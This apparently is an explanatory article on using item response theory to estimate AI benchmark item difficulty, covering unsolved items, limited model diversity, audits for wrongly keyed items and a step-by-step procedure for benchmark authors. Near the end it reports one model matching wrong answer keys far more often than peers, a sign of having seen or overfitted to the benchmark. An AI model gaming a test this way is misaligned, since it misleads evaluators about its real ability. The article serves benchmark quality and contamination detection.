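In an item response model, an item that every system fails has no finite difficulty estimate. Suppose ten systems of ability 2 each try an item once and all fail. The probability of this result is 0.1% if the item's difficulty is 2, 28% if it is 4, 83% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 8. The probability keeps rising with difficulty, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. The results are evidence against a difficulty below about 3 but set no upper limit.

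A prior makes the estimate finite but also largely determines it. With a normal prior centred on 0, the most probable difficulty of every such item in this example is 2.9 if the prior's standard deviation is 1 and 4.9 if it is 3.

When the task has no formal structure, the author has three other ways to place such an item:

- **Human times.** The author fits a line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human working time for items that some systems solve, then extends it. Suppose that difficulty rises by 0.5 for each doubling of time and that items typically deviate from the line by 1.2 (invented numbers). A 32-hour task would then be 1.5 units harder than a typical four-hour task, give or take about 2.4. This assumes that the line stays straight, and few people finish very long tasks under timed conditions.
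- **Expert ranking.** Specialists can put the unsolved items in order, but a ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. The author should mix in items of known difficulty without identifying them. If the specialists misorder those, their ranking of the others deserves little trust.
- **Linking items.** These are old items that stay in the benchmark so that new systems can be placed on the same scale. Suppose that a new system's results on them put its ability at 5, and that it solves a previously unsolved item in three of ten attempts. The item's difficulty is then about 5.8.

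A hard item's difficulty can be measured only with linking items, and only once a system sometimes solves the hard item. Some of the linking items must also be difficult enough that this system doesn't solve them all. Until then, test results give only a lower limit on an unsolved item's difficulty, and human completion times or expert judgment give a rough estimate.

### Too few different models

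Difficulty estimates can be imprecise even for items that some systems solve. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) shows in simulations that the standard errors of item parameters fall in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of different models, so halving the error takes four times as many models.

Repeated attempts by the same model do not replace additional models. If nine models whose abilities equal an item's difficulty each try it once, the standard error of the difficulty is 0.67. Forty attempts by each would reduce it to 0.11, but the estimate would still describe only how hard the item is for those nine models. Wang and colleagues tested this by leaving out each of their nine models in turn. The typical item's estimated difficulty changed by about 0.1, and one item in 20 changed by at least 0.3 to 0.5, depending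 on the category. The median change was 2.5 to 3.6 times what random variation between attempts would produce.

An item's difficulty is especially hard to estimate when the item barely distinguishes strong models from weak ones. In the two-parameter model, the exponent a(θ − b), where a is discrimination and b is difficulty, can be written as aθ + k, so b equals −k/a. Changing k from −0.5 to −0.6 moves the difficulty from 0.5 to 0.6 if a is 1, but from 5 to 6 if a is 0.1. Of the 270 high-school mathematics questions that Takayama and Shimizu analysed, 121 had an estimated discrimination of zero.

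When evaluators can see the probability that a model gives to the correct option, they can use it instead of a right-or-wrong score. In simulations that started with 100 models scored right or wrong, adding 50 models scored by probability improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong. But the two kinds of score must measure the same thing. In real data for 22 models, the average probability given to the correct option was lower than the share of correct answers, so combining the two shifted the ability estimates.

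### Faulty items that look hard

A wrong answer key or a broken test makes an item appear difficult because even capable systems fail it. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 500 items are faulty and no system can pass them. These items account for 17% of failures for a system that solves 80% of the sound items, and 68% for one that solves 98%. As systems improve, faulty items make up a growing share of the items that still appear hard.

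Audits have found many such mistakes in leading benchmarks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) presents a corrected edition of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of all its problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. Of these, at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

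OpenAI chose those 138 problems because models failed them, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A system that failed only these 82 would score 84%, and its progress would appear to level off there.

Item response theory can help find faulty items. On a sound item, however hard, stronger models should succeed at least as often as weaker ones. If the answer key is wrong, stronger models are more likely to give the true answer and receive no credit. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for this pattern with a four-parameter curve:

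P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

Here d is the success rate that an extremely strong model would approach. They first estimate the models' abilities, using only items on which stronger models generally do better. Then they fit each item twice, once with d fixed at 1, so that the curve rises towards 1, and once with d fixed at 0, so that it eventually falls to 0. They flag the item if the results are more probable under the falling curve.

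The next table shows two invented items that 30% of models answer correctly. The fit is the average log-likelihood per model, so values closer to zero are better:

| Item | Weaker half correct | Stronger half correct | Fit of rising curve | Fit of falling curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard but sound | 10% | 50% | −0.51 | −0.61 |
| Wrong answer key | 50% | 10% | −0.61 | −0.51 |

The average score cannot distinguish the two items, but the curves can.

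Land and Bikel applied the method to seven benchmarks with 20,986 items and 114 models. Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% were mislabelled. Another AI model judged which items were mislabelled, so this figure is less certain than one from a full human review. A simpler method, which ranks items by how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key, reached 91.5%. A benchmark author without statistical software can therefore get most of the benefit by rechecking the items that the best models fail.

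The errors came mainly from automatic labelling rules, mistakes copied from older datasets, and questions with no single best answer. Items with these errors can also reveal cheating or overfitting. One model matched the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, which suggests it had seen the benchmark's answers or been tuned too closely to it.

The audit is least useful for the hardest items. If no model solves an item, its results show no rising or falling pattern, so Land and Bikel have to leave it out of the fit. The method also suits multiple-choice tests best, because weaker models sometimes choose the wrongly keyed option. On a test with open answers, hardly any model would give the same wrong answer as the key, so a faulty item would look just like an extremely hard one. A person has to check the solution and the scoring to tell them apart.

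### A procedure for benchmark authors

An author can combine these methods as follows:

1. **Define the range.** Decide which real-world quantity the scores should predict and which difficulties matter for it. Include tasks well above the level of today's strongest systems, with human times or rated demands as a provisional scale.
2. **Set the number of items.** With n evenly spaced items per unit of difficulty on the one-parameter scale, the standard error of an ability well inside the range is about 1/√n. For a standard error of 0.2, this means 25 items per unit, or 250 for a range of ten units. At either end of the range, the standard error is about 40% larger.
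3. **Write items for every part of the range.** Rate each item before running any AI system, and record why it should be hard. Use varied tasks, so that one trick doesn't solve a whole group, and don't create hard items merely by joining easy ones together.
4. **Check the answers and the scoring.** Have a second specialist solve each item without seeing the key. Run automated tests on several different correct solutions and on plausible wrong ones. Recheck anything taken from an older benchmark.
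5. **Calibrate on many different models.** Include weak and strong models from several developers, and repeat attempts to reduce random variation. With only a few dozen models, use the one-parameter curve, since they provide too little data to estimate every item's discrimination.
6. **Audit the results.** Review items that the strongest models fail, starting with those that weaker models solve more often. Have a person check every item that no model solves, then remove or repair the faulty ones and fit the model again.
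7. **Fill the gaps.** Plot items and models together on the original difficulty scale. Where items are missing, rewrite neighbouring ones or search for items that a model at that level solves half the time, and put the new items through steps 4 to 6.
8. **Mark the top as provisional.** List unsolved items separately, with a lower limit for their difficulty and any estimate from human times or experts. If a system solves every item that has a measured difficulty, report only a lower limit for its ability.
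9. **Maintain the scale.** Keep a private set of linking items across the whole range, and fix their difficulties when adding new items. Adaptive testing can reduce the cost of routine evaluations, but run the full benchmark on some new systems to check that the old difficulties still hold. If some linking items have become much easier than others of similar difficulty, check whether their answers have leaked before using them again.
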